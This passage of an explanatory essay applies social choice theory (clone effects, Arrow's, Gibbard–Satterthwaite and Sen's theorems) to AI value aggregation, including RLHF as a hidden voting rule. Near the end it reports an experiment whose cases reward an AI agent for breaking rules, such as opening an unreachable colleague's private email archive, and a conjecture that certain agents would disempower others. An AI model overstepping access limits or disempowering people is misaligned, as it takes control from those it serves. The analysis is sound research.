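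They fix this by giving each option a size, as they do for variance. An option's Borda score is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If the two ways of flipping the switch split the original option's size between them, diverting the train wins again.

Sizes solve the problem for exact copies, but only partly for near-copies. Suppose each use of the land has size one third, and Dense is divided equally into two versions that everyone ranks in the same order. Sparse still wins, by 0.133 to 0.100 for the better version of Dense. With three versions, the best one wins by 0.156 to 0.133, because it gets credit for ranking above the other two. Dividing Wild and Sparse in the same way would restore the balance, but somebody would have to notice that this was needed.

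It is also unclear what should determine an option's size. If size depends on the number of ways to carry out the option, then the design of a railway switch again affects whether five people die. If size depends on moral significance, the theories will disagree about how large each option is.

Other rules resist copies without using sizes. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test called *independence of clones*. Clones are options that every voter ranks together, with no other option between them. Adding or removing a clone shouldn't change whether one of the clones wins or which of the other options wins. Instant runoff and maximal lotteries pass this test. Plurality voting fails because similar options split the vote, as A's two footpaths did in the moral parliament.

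Tideman also designed *ranked pairs*, a Condorcet method that resists clones. It goes through the pairwise victories from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. In the land example, ranked pairs selects Sparse with or without the extra towns, as every Condorcet method does, because Sparse beats every other option head to head in both cases.

Under approval voting, adding a copy of an option doesn't change the approvals that existing options receive if each group's standard for approval stays fixed. But the winner can change if each group approves every option it scores above its average for the listed options. In this case, Wild wins at first. Adding an identical copy of Wild lowers C's average from about 48 to about 36, so C now approves Dense, and Dense wins.

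A clone-resistant rule is therefore more attractive than the Borda count when someone can easily add options. But if even one voter ranks sparse settlement between two versions of the town, those versions no longer count as clones and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### When the AI writes the list

In most elections, officials settle the list of candidates before anyone votes. An AI that makes its own plans also chooses which options to compare, and it can easily produce thousands of variants. A town has more details to vary than a wilderness, so an ordinary search might find ten versions of dense settlement but only one each of Sparse and Wild. If everyone ranked the ten in the same order, the best would have a Borda score of 9.90, against 7.05 for Sparse and 4.95 for Wild. The AI would build densely because of how it searched, even if nobody had tried to manipulate the result.

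Leaving out an option can matter as much as adding one. In the hiring case, the Borda count selects the young man. If the single mother withdraws, the graduate beats him by 60 to 40, even though no theory has changed its ranking of the two.

A designer could have the AI sort similar options into types, hold a vote on the types, and then choose an option within the winning type. How the options are sorted can also decide the result. Suppose the first vote is on whether to mix homes and nature, and each group votes for the type that contains its favourite. Groups A and B reject mixing by 80 to 20, which eliminates Sparse, and Dense then beats Wild by 55 to 45. If the first vote is instead on whether to settle the land at all, settlement wins by 55 to 45, which eliminates Wild, and Sparse then beats Dense by 65 to 35.

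Long lists also lead people to rank only their top few options. Terzopoulou and Endriss compare several proposed ways of extending the Borda count to such partial rankings. The choice of method can change the result even with three options. Suppose A ranks Wild first and leaves the other two unranked. If unranked options get no points from A, Wild and Dense tie at 0.90 and Sparse falls to 0.75. If the unranked options share the points that A would have given them, Dense wins with 1.125, ahead of Sparse with 0.975. The AI could instead predict how A would have ranked the rest, but the result would then depend on its guess about whether A prefers sparse or dense settlement.

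## Which impossibility theorems bind which procedures?

Suppose someone is equally confident in three moral theories. The first ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst, the second ranks them y, z, x, and the third ranks them z, x, y. Newberry and Ord use this case to show how a moral parliament's majority preferences can be inconsistent. Two thirds of the delegates prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, so whichever option the parliament chooses, a two-thirds majority would prefer a particular alternative.

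The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that in a cycle, each party has a best option it could choose, but the majority has none.

The groups' rankings of the three land uses don't produce a cycle. The uses run from least to most built, and each group likes a use less the further it is from the group's favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences never form a cycle under these conditions. But a small change in one group's ranking would create one. If group B preferred wild land to sparse settlement, perhaps because it hoped to build there later, Wild would beat Sparse by 80 to 20, Sparse would beat Dense by 65 to 35, and Dense would beat Wild by 55 to 45.

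### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better than majority voting. Earlier writers had mostly examined one rule at a time. Arrow instead listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet, and asked which rules meet them all:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
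- *Weak Pareto*: if every party prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no party whose preferences the result always follows, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the way the result ranks x against y depends only on how each party ranks x against y.

Arrow proved that no rule for a finite number of parties meets all five conditions if there are three or more options. Majority voting on pairs of options breaks the second condition. The Borda count always gives a ranking, but it breaks independence. For example, Wild and Dense tie at 0.90 points on the groups' original rankings. If B moves Wild above Sparse, Wild rises to 1.25 and Dense stays at 0.90, even though no group has changed how it ranks Wild against Dense.

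One standard proof starts from the power all the parties have when they agree, and shows that a single party must have the same power. A group *prevails* on x over y if x ranks above y in the result whenever all the group's members rank x above y and everyone else ranks y above x.

1. A group that prevails on one pair prevails on all of them. Suppose it prevails on x over y. Let its members rank the options x, y, z, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z. The result puts x above y because the group prevails, and y above z because everybody agrees about that, so it puts x above z. The others could have ranked x and z either way. By independence, the group therefore gets its way on x over z whatever the others think. Similar steps extend its power to every other pair.
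2. A prevailing group with at least two members contains a smaller prevailing group. Divide it into two parts, and let the first part rank the options x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and everyone outside the group z, x, y. These are the rankings in Newberry and Ord's cycle. Both parts put y above z, so the result does too. If the result also ranks x at least as high as y, then x comes above z, which only the first part wants. If it ranks y above x, only the second part wants that. In both cases one part has prevailed on some pair against everyone else, and by the first step it prevails on every pair.
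3. By the Pareto condition, all the parties together prevail. Repeating the second step eventually leaves a group of one, who is a dictator.

A designer can't avoid impossibility theorems just by giving up the full ranking, even though forced resolution requires only a decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for rules that select only a winner or a set of acceptable options.

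Some theorists, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude from Arrow's theorem that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others reply that nobody can reasonably demand all five conditions. Independence is probably the easiest to doubt. It links what a rule does with one set of preferences to what it does with another, and the economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that no such link is needed. He thought that if tastes changed, there would be a new ranking of the options. The designer of an AI does have to plan for many sets of preferences, because she writes the rule before she knows them. She can still drop independence, but then opinions about a third use of the land can settle the choice between the other two.

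### Why measuring intensity is not enough

Arrow's rules use rankings and ignore how strongly anyone feels. He left intensities out because, in his words, "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Amartya Sen extended the framework to cardinal utilities and showed in 1970 that measuring them isn't enough to avoid Arrow's result. The impossibility still holds if changing the zero and unit of one party's scale must never affect the outcome.

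To see why, suppose a rule must rank Wild against Sparse. Independence lets it use only the groups' scores for those two options. Group A scores them at 100 and 10, but on another equally good scale for A they would be 1 and 0, so the gap of 90 shows only that A prefers Wild. The size of a gap is meaningful only in comparison with another gap. Independence rules out comparing it with another of A's gaps, which would involve a third option, and separate scales rule out comparing it with another party's gap. The rule can therefore use only the order in which each group ranks the two options, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

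A weighted sum avoids Arrow's theorem if the parties' units are comparable. If the scores for the land share a common unit, Wild's total of 45 and Dense's total of 44 don't depend on what anyone thinks of Sparse, and the sum meets all five of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for utilities. Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add the utilities but doesn't supply the common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sen's view that comparisons between people may be justifiable when a planner is judging how well off they would be. There is less reason to use such comparisons in a rule for counting votes. An AI could be doing either, and its designer would have to decide which before she could know whether a weighted sum avoids the theorem.

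Normalization also produces a common scale, but the scale depends on third options, so it violates independence. Suppose group C comes to like sparse settlement less, so that with equal ranges its score for Dense rises from 45 to 75. Dense then totals 50 and beats Wild, although no group has changed its ranking of those two. Broad normalization spreads this dependence over everything the AI might ever decide, which makes it harder to exploit, but C's opinions about other matters would still affect the choice between Wild and Dense.

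One can defend this dependence because C's opinion of sparse settlement is some evidence of how much C cares about dense settlement. But the same numbers would appear if C had become indifferent to the whole question and disliked sparse settlement only a little more than before. A designer who could tell these cases apart could already compare C's feelings with the other groups' and would not need the normalization.

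Nash's solution doesn't compare utilities between parties, but it violates Arrow's independence condition because its ranking of two options also depends on the disagreement point, the fallback if the parties don't agree. Suppose two parties have equal weight. Option x gives them 60 and 30, option y gives them 40 each, and the fallback gives them 0. Multiplying the parties' gains over the fallback gives 1,800 for x and 1,600 for y, so x wins. If the second party comes to value the fallback at 20, the products become 600 and 800, and y wins, even though neither party has changed how it values x or y. Nash's own independence axiom still holds, because it concerns removing options while the disagreement point stays fixed.

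A fixed fallback, such as the present state of the world, at least brings only one outside option into the comparison. If the fallback is each party's worst option, adding an option like the waste dump can also affect the comparison.

### When parties misreport

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule receives everyone's true preferences, but under many rules parties can do better by misreporting them. Under instant runoff, for example, honest rankings lead to dense settlement, which is group A's worst outcome. If A's members falsely rank Sparse first, Sparse gets 65% of the first choices and wins immediately, and A scores 10 instead of 0.

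Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this problem is general. If a rule picks a single winner from the parties' rankings without using chance, and at least three options could win, then either one party always gets its way (a dictatorship) or some party can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard's version also covers ballots with scores or grades. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship or allows only two outcomes, a party's best ballot sometimes depends on how the others vote.

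Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, disputes that misreporting is a fault. He argues that strategic behaviour makes voting rules violate any condition that would distinguish them, so the conditions are a poor way to judge rules. He prefers to judge outcomes by total utility, and finds strategic voting beneficial by that measure. His argument concerns how voters realistically behave, and it need not hold in every case. For example, when A misreports under instant runoff, the weighted sum falls from 44 to 31.5.

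Gibbard showed in 1977 that a rule that uses a lottery can avoid ever rewarding misreporting. But if the rule also never gives any chance to an option that everyone ranks below another, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one party, with odds fixed in advance, and adopts that party's favourite. A party's ballot matters only if that party is drawn, so it has no reason to misreport its favourite. Aanund Hylland extended the result in 1980 to rules that let parties score how strongly they prefer each option.

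A random dictator, however, never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite, even if everyone would prefer it to the lottery. Newberry and Ord's parliament adds negotiation for this reason. But once delegates negotiate, a party can gain by pretending to care more about an issue than it does.

### Does this matter if the AI can read preferences?

Moral theories can't misreport their rankings, as MacAskill and colleagues noted. An AI that serves people might avoid the problem of misreporting too, by predicting what they want from other evidence instead of having them vote. If its predictions were accurate, group A couldn't pretend to like sparse settlement best.

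When people know that an AI infers their preferences from their behaviour, they have a reason to behave differently, which makes accurate inference harder. Somebody who wants to influence the land decision might take long walks in the forest just to be counted as valuing it, or complain about crowding that she hardly notices.

Even if the AI reads people's values perfectly, they can still have an incentive to change those values beforehand. If A's members could teach themselves to like Sparse best, instant runoff would choose Sparse instead of Dense, which they would prefer by their present values. The theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite apply to choosing which values to acquire just as they apply to choosing which ranking to report, with present values in place of true preferences and acquired values in place of the ballot.

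Adults can't easily choose their deepest values, and the kind of extrapolation Yudkowsky proposed might undo a change someone made for tactical reasons. The problem seems more serious when one party shapes another's values, as parents and religious movements already do with children. A government can also rewrite the purpose of a public body, and a developer can retrain an AI system, which would matter if such bodies or systems counted as parties. If weights depend on headcount, a group could also gain influence by recruiting, and choosing a dictator at random wouldn't prevent this.

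A designer could reduce these incentives by using the values people held before anyone knew about the procedure. The AI would then ignore sincere changes of mind as well as tactical ones. This may be acceptable for a single decision about land, but over several decades it would bind people to views they had abandoned.

### Private choices and unanimous wishes

In 1970 Sen published another impossibility theorem, this one about private matters, which requires neither independence nor a consistent ranking. Sen thought that if you want pink walls and everything else stays the same, society should let you have them, even if most people would prefer them white. His condition of *minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each have some pair of options where their own preference decides society's. He proved that no rule can combine this with unrestricted domain and the Pareto condition.

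His example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather endure the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd likes the thought of Prude having to read it. If each man has the right to decide what he himself reads, then nobody reading the book ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. Lewd therefore gets the book, even though both men would prefer Prude to have it.

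Any procedure that always follows a unanimous preference will therefore override somebody's private choice for some sets of preferences. This includes weighted sums with positive weights, and Nash bargaining when the three outcomes are the only options and both men prefer each of them to the fallback. A ban on interfering in private matters sometimes leads to an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one.

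Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could waive their rights. Prude would agree to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and both would get what they preferred. An AI could enforce the agreement, but only by monitoring what two people read at home. The AI could instead ignore preferences about other people's private lives, much as Cederborg proposes to ignore hostile ones. Lewd would then read the book and Prude would not. Ignoring these preferences seems the better default for a system that serves millions, because it doesn't let people gain bargaining power by taking an interest in their neighbours' habits. However, someone would have to decide which matters are private.

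Limits on harm need not cause this conflict. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training methods that maximise total welfare while limiting harm to individuals or groups. If such a limit is a minimum level of each person's own utility, it can never block a change that everyone prefers, because that change raises everyone's utility. Sen's conflict arises when a right protects a particular choice even though the right's holder would be happier giving it up.

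### Do the theorems rule out aligned AI?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to language models trained on human comparisons. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align these models democratically, and from Sen's that aligning a model with everyone's values is impossible.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all five conditions. Mishra's advice that developers should disclose the rule they use depends on democratic rules disagreeing, which the theorem doesn't show. A simple example is enough, and his own works once an error is corrected. In his example, 30% of annotators rank three outputs in the order 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Mishra writes that plurality voting selects output 1, but it selects output 2, which has the most first choices. Instant runoff selects output 1, so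 the two rules disagree, which supports his advice.

A more serious problem is that Mishra's example for Sen's theorem doesn't produce the contradiction he claims. Two annotators consider three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). The first annotator ranks them 3, 1, 2, and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra says that respecting individual rights puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this contradicts the Pareto condition. But the resulting order, 2, 3, 1, satisfies that condition. Both annotators prefer 3 to 1, so no right is needed to settle that pair, and they disagree about the other two pairs, so the Pareto condition doesn't apply to those. To reproduce Sen's cycle, the second annotator would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the views Mishra gives that annotator.

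Even a correct example would not support Mishra's conclusion that any such model "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". Sen's theorem shows that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict, but many real combinations may not. Mishra recommends building separate models for particular groups of users. This could give people more control over their own conversations, but Prude might still object to what Lewd's model tells Lewd. The theorem still applies, and building separate models is a decision to favour private choice in such cases.

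Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, is less worried about Arrow's theorem. He attributes it to incomparable preferences and the need for honest reporting, neither of which may apply to an AI. He is right about incomparability if real comparisons are available, but honest reporting is a concern of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, not Arrow's.

His main argument uses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. They matter for the land, because dense settlement might lead to more people being born. The simplest one has four conditions, which the following invented numbers illustrate:

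1. Start with a population in which everyone has a welfare of 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding a huge number of people at 1 doesn't make things worse, since everyone gains and the new lives are worth living.
2. If the added group is large enough, giving everybody a welfare of 2 is at least as good, because it removes the inequality.
3. Raising everybody from 2 to 3 is better.
4. The original population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have a welfare as low as 3.

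Together, the first three conditions imply that the final population is better than the original, but the fourth rules this out. Every complete ranking of the populations therefore violates at least one condition.

Eckersley proposes to make the AI uncertain instead. If the AI may leave some comparisons open, at least two of the four must stay open. Alternatively, it could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 100%, and at least one condition has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. For a cycle of n conditions, that minimum is 1/n.

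The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish his conclusion that high-stakes systems should avoid complete rankings, because an uncertain system still has to act. If it gives each possible ranking a scale and maximises the probability-weighted sum, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend for moral uncertainty, the sums form another complete ranking, which also breaks one of the conditions. If it instead acts on whichever comparison is more likely to be correct, it can cycle. If four rankings are equally likely and each breaks a different condition, every step in the list is 75% likely to be right, so the system would move from the first population to the last and then back to the first, as in Newberry and Ord's cycle but with probabilities in place of votes.

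Eckersley suggests other responses, including asking for human supervision and choosing at random among the options that are likely enough to be best. Random choice at least avoids sacrificing the same principle every time. These policies are reasonable for a system that can wait or spread its decisions over many cases, but they need a separate justification, because the impossibility theorem doesn't favor them over giving up one of the four conditions. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents usually won't. He offers no proof, and neither claim follows from the theorems.

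### What each procedure gives up

The table lists the assumption or condition from Arrow's framework that each procedure drops. Procedures that return a lottery give up a fixed ranking of the options. Of the procedures that always return a decision, only the random dictator never rewards a party for misreporting its preferences.

| Procedure | What it drops | Practical result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with real comparisons between parties | The assumption that units are incomparable | Somebody must measure the units, and an error of about 3% in B's can change the choice |
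| Weighted sum, with normalized scales | Independence | C's opinion of Sparse can decide between Wild and Dense |
| Nash bargaining | Independence, through the disagreement point | A party gains if its fallback improves |
| Moral parliament, decided by lottery | A fixed ranking | An option with few votes can win the draw |
| Moral parliament, decided by most votes | Independence | Removing Sparse from the agenda changes the choice from Wild to Dense |
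| Pairwise majority voting | Social ordering | A cycle can leave no winner |
| Plurality, instant runoff, Borda count and ranked pairs | Independence | Opinions about a third option can reverse the order of two others |
| Approval voting | The restriction to rankings | The choice depends on where each party sets its standard |
| Maximal lottery | A fixed ranking | When majorities form a cycle, chance decides |
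| Random dictator | A fixed ranking | Honesty is safe, but a compromise that everyone prefers to the lottery is never chosen unless it is somebody's favourite |

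## What happens when these procedures are applied to AI systems?

Developers already settle value conflicts through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. They fit a single scoring function, the *reward model*, to all the annotators' choices. Training usually includes a penalty for moving the language model too far from its original behaviour.

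The standard reward model assumes that people pick answer x over answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is an answer's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952. The formula suits a single person who makes occasional mistakes, but when developers fit it to many people's choices, it treats lasting disagreements as mistakes too. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted scores as the utilities of a "mythical user".

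### The voting rule inside RLHF

The fitting step finds the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. These scores predict each answer's actual overall win rate against the others. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by win rate, as a Borda count does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) pointed this out for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament. The match with a Borda count is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently of the rest.

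If annotators from the three groups compared the uses of the land and always picked the one they preferred, Sparse would win 60% of its comparisons, and Wild and Dense would each win 45%. RLHF would give Sparse the highest score, as the Borda count does.

Real annotators are less consistent, especially when their preferences are slight. Suppose a group picks one use over another with probability σ(β × the difference between the group's utilities for them), where utilities run from 0 to 1 and a higher β means people more reliably pick the use they prefer. Group A prefers Sparse to Dense by 0.1, so at β = 5 its members pick Sparse 62% of the time. The table gives each use's win rate in this invented case.

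| β | Wild | Sparse | Dense | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 47.0% | 51.4% | Wild |
| 5 | 50.4% | 46.7% | 52.9% | Dense |
| 10 | 47.2% | 51.8% | 51.0% | Sparse |
| No mistakes | 45.0% | 60.0% | 45.0% | Sparse |

Each use wins in at least one row, although the groups' values are the same in all of them. When people's choices are very noisy, win rates are nearly proportional to the strength of their preferences, so RLHF ranks the uses in the same order as the weighted sum. Only the direction of a preference counts if people always choose the option they prefer. A developer who trains annotators to answer more consistently could therefore change which use wins.

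Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems process the picks further before fitting scores, replacing the annotators' split on each comparison with the majority's choice. The fitted scores then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. With decisive annotators, Sparse wins two contests, Dense one and Wild none, so Wild and Dense are no longer tied. Developers who saw this step only as a way to clean up noisy data would not realise that it changed the voting rule.

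### Failures that come from the reward model

A Borda count at least guarantees that an option everyone prefers to another will score higher. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a trained reward model can rank an answer below another that every annotator thinks is worse. Their proof covers models that compute an answer's score as a weighted sum of fixed features, and it applies to a broad family of fitting methods, including the standard one. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the result to richer kinds of reward model.

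A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model's only feature is length, and people compare answers of 100, 200 and 1,000 words. Everyone likes the longest answer best and prefers the 100-word answer to the 200-word one. The fitted model learns that longer is better, because that rule correctly predicts two of the three comparisons, the ones with the largest differences in length. It therefore scores the 200-word answer above the 100-word one. Real reward models use many features, but they also have to score answers nobody has compared, so what they learn from one pair affects their scores for others.

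Annotators rarely all agree, so the theorem matters mainly as a warning that a voting rule chosen for its guaranteed properties can lose them when a neural network has to approximate the rule.

RLHF also shares the Borda count's vulnerability to near-copies, which is a more serious problem for text than for land. A language model can express one answer in dozens of ways, and the number of paraphrases in the training data is a poor guide to what people value. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that answers in a crowded region count for less. These weights resemble the sizes that MacAskill and colleagues give to options and have the same drawback, since somebody must decide which answers are close to each other.

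### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues ask whether training on comparisons at least produces a model that serves people well on average. They measure a method's *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, taking the population for which this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means some population gets only a third of the average utility it could have had.

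They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users choose noisily as described above, with the same β. They consider one prompt at a time and let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so the losses they find don't come from a shortage of data.

Some loss is unavoidable because σ is nonlinear. Suppose β is 5, and 40% of people value a first answer at 1 and a second at 0, while the other 60% value the first at 0 and the second at about 0.32. People then pick each answer half the time, as they would if everyone were indifferent, even though the first answer is worth 0.40 on average and the second only 0.19. If the two answers' values were swapped, the second would be better on average, but the comparisons would look the same.

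Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). This is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10, and it approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The bound also applies when users supply several comparisons, if the method meets a weak condition, as the Borda count and maximal lotteries both do. The table gives their results for large β, including those for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but is equivalent to RLHF under their assumptions.

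| Method | No limit on how far training can change the model | With such a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β |
| Training towards a maximal lottery | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Lower bound for any method with one comparison per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |

When developers limit how far training can move a model, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded for a fixed β if the two answers in each comparison aren't drawn independently. Developers normally set such a limit, so the right-hand column is closer to practice.

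These figures describe the worst population, not a typical one. In the land example, choosing Sparse instead of Wild gives a ratio of only 45 to 31.5, or 1.43. A good average can also hide a group that does badly, and more recent work such as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for groups.

The shared β also determines how one person's utility compares with another's, a problem that earlier procedures struggled with. In this model, how consistently someone chooses is the only evidence of how much she cares, so a careful annotator appears to have strong preferences and a hurried one appears nearly indifferent. If carefulness varies between groups, the "average utility" in these theorems partly measures how carefully people annotate.

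Asking each person for slightly more information could help more than changing the voting rule. With only one comparison per person, a designer can't tell an indifferent population from one divided between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences. The designer could then use any rule that needs utilities, including ones that favour equality. The researchers also mention that the time someone takes to choose gives information about how strongly they feel. The designer would still have to decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

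### Training towards a maximal lottery

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose replacing the Borda count outright. In their example, two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue has a majority of first choices, but across all the pairwise comparisons red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF would favour red. Without green on the list, blue would win by three votes to two.

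A maximal lottery selects blue in both cases, because blue is the Condorcet winner. When majorities form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among several options, whereas under RLHF small chance differences in training would probably make the model favour one of them.

Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which is named after Nash equilibrium, not Nash's bargaining solution. They train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, rather than to give each answer a single score. Two versions of the language model then compete to write the preferred answer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither version could do better by answering differently. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery if training doesn't pull the language model back towards its original version.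 In their controlled experiments, the method followed majorities and handled cycles and irrelevant options better than standard RLHF did.

The colour example is weaker evidence against RLHF than it looks. Two of the five people like blue least, and nobody ranks red below second. If the three who prefer blue do so only slightly, red is the better answer for the group. The rankings don't show how strong their preference is, and the case for blue depends on thinking that a majority should get its way however weak its preference.

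A maximal lottery also does little for minorities, even though it uses chance. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every other, the lottery always picks that answer, while a random dictator would let someone from the other 49% decide in 49% of draws. For the land, the maximal lottery selects the same use as the Borda count in every row of the first table. Its advantages are a better worst-case guarantee and resistance to exact copies, though Halpern and colleagues note that even very close copies can change its result if they aren't exact.

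### Four sets of real choices

Researchers can also compare the procedures on choices people have made. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses choices about which patient should receive a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, which answer from a language model is better, and whom a runaway vehicle should spare. The food data come from 19 people involved in a food-rescue programme, and the language-model data come from 2,387 annotators.

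The researchers described each option by between 5 and 20 features, such as a patient's years on the waiting list, and estimated how much weight each person gave each feature. They could then calculate how well any decision rule would serve each person. A person counts as harmed if the rule serves them worse than a coin toss between the two options would.

The table shows how much lower total welfare is under a random dictator than under a sum that weights everyone equally. The majority margin measures how lopsided people's votes were. The accuracy column shows how often the estimated preferences predicted a person's choices in cases not used to estimate them.

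| Choices about | Accuracy on new choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by the random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Donated food | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Runaway vehicles | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is smallest where people agree most. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features counted in an option's favour but disagreed about how much weight each should get. In the other two datasets, people often wanted opposite things.

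The result for runaway vehicles is less reliable than the others. The estimated preferences predicted choices correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a stricter measure that penalises overconfidence, their predictions were worse than giving every option a 50% chance. Some of the apparent disagreement in that data is therefore probably error in the estimates. Even in the kidney data, where people answered hundreds of questions, they changed their answer on 6.9% of repeated comparisons.

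On the language-model data, the weighted sum, RLHF and the random dictator all left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would. Another procedure maximised total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum level. Average welfare fell as that minimum rose, mostly because the procedure had to accommodate a small number of people with unusual preferences.

A floor on each person's score works much better over many decisions than over one. If nobody may do worse than under a random choice among the three uses of the land, A must score at least 36.7, B at least 40 and C at least 48.3. Every lottery over the three uses is Pareto efficient, so the only one that meets all three floors is the random choice itself. With thousands of questions to decide, a model can favor each person on the questions that matter most to them, which leaves much more room to protect people and still get a good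 result.

The same paper shows that RLHF can also behave like a random dictator. This is compatible with the Borda result, because both follow from the way the fitted scores match people's observed choices. If the system chooses between two options at the rates the reward model predicts, and annotators are decisive and equally represented on every question, each person's expected welfare is the same as if the system picked an annotator at random for each question and copied her choice. If developers instead train the system to maximise its score, it chooses the Borda winner every time. How strongly they train it to do so therefore helps determine whether minorities get a share of the decisions or none.

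When annotators' choices are noisy, an annotator who pretends to be more certain than she is gains influence over the result. This advantage disappears in the limit where everyone is perfectly decisive.

### Agents that vote or bargain

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, who proposed the principle of Proportional Say, tested two procedures on simple simulated trolley problems in 2020. In *Nash voting*, a separate learner represents each moral theory and has a limited number of votes to cast for or against each action. The learners train together until none can gain by voting differently. They tend to put their votes on their favourite actions, so a compromise that is nobody's favourite can lose even when it looks best overall. *Variance voting* takes a weighted sum of the theories' scores after scaling them to equal variance. It can choose such a compromise, but its choice depends on which options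 are listed.

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could imagine a bargain between the people affected by a decision. Their ideal is Nash's bargaining solution, but working it out takes a lot of resources. They therefore want an AI to follow ordinary rules in routine cases and simulate a negotiation when a case is unusual and the stakes are high.

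With help from a language model, they wrote 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule, and gave them to four models. Half the cases were "hard", meaning that breaking the rule would be a small intrusion with a large benefit to everybody. In one of these, an assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of a colleague who can't be reached. Opening the archive would save a project that secures her job and a $1.2 million bonus pool for her team. In the "easy" half, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small gain to one party.

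Each model answered under four sets of instructions: give a plain yes or no, apply the obvious rules, simulate a bargain, or first decide whether rules or bargaining suited the case. All the approaches were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, the rule-based approach often failed, while simulated bargaining was nearly perfect but produced the most text. Letting the model choose its method fell between those two in both accuracy and amount of text, and helped the smallest model most.

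These results are weak evidence that simulated bargaining finds good decisions. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves by mutual benefit, and the bargaining instructions told the models to maximise it and ignore other ideas of morality. The correct answer was "yes" in every hard case and "no" in every easy one. The experiment mostly shows that the models could recognise a deal that benefits everybody and follow an instruction to accept it.

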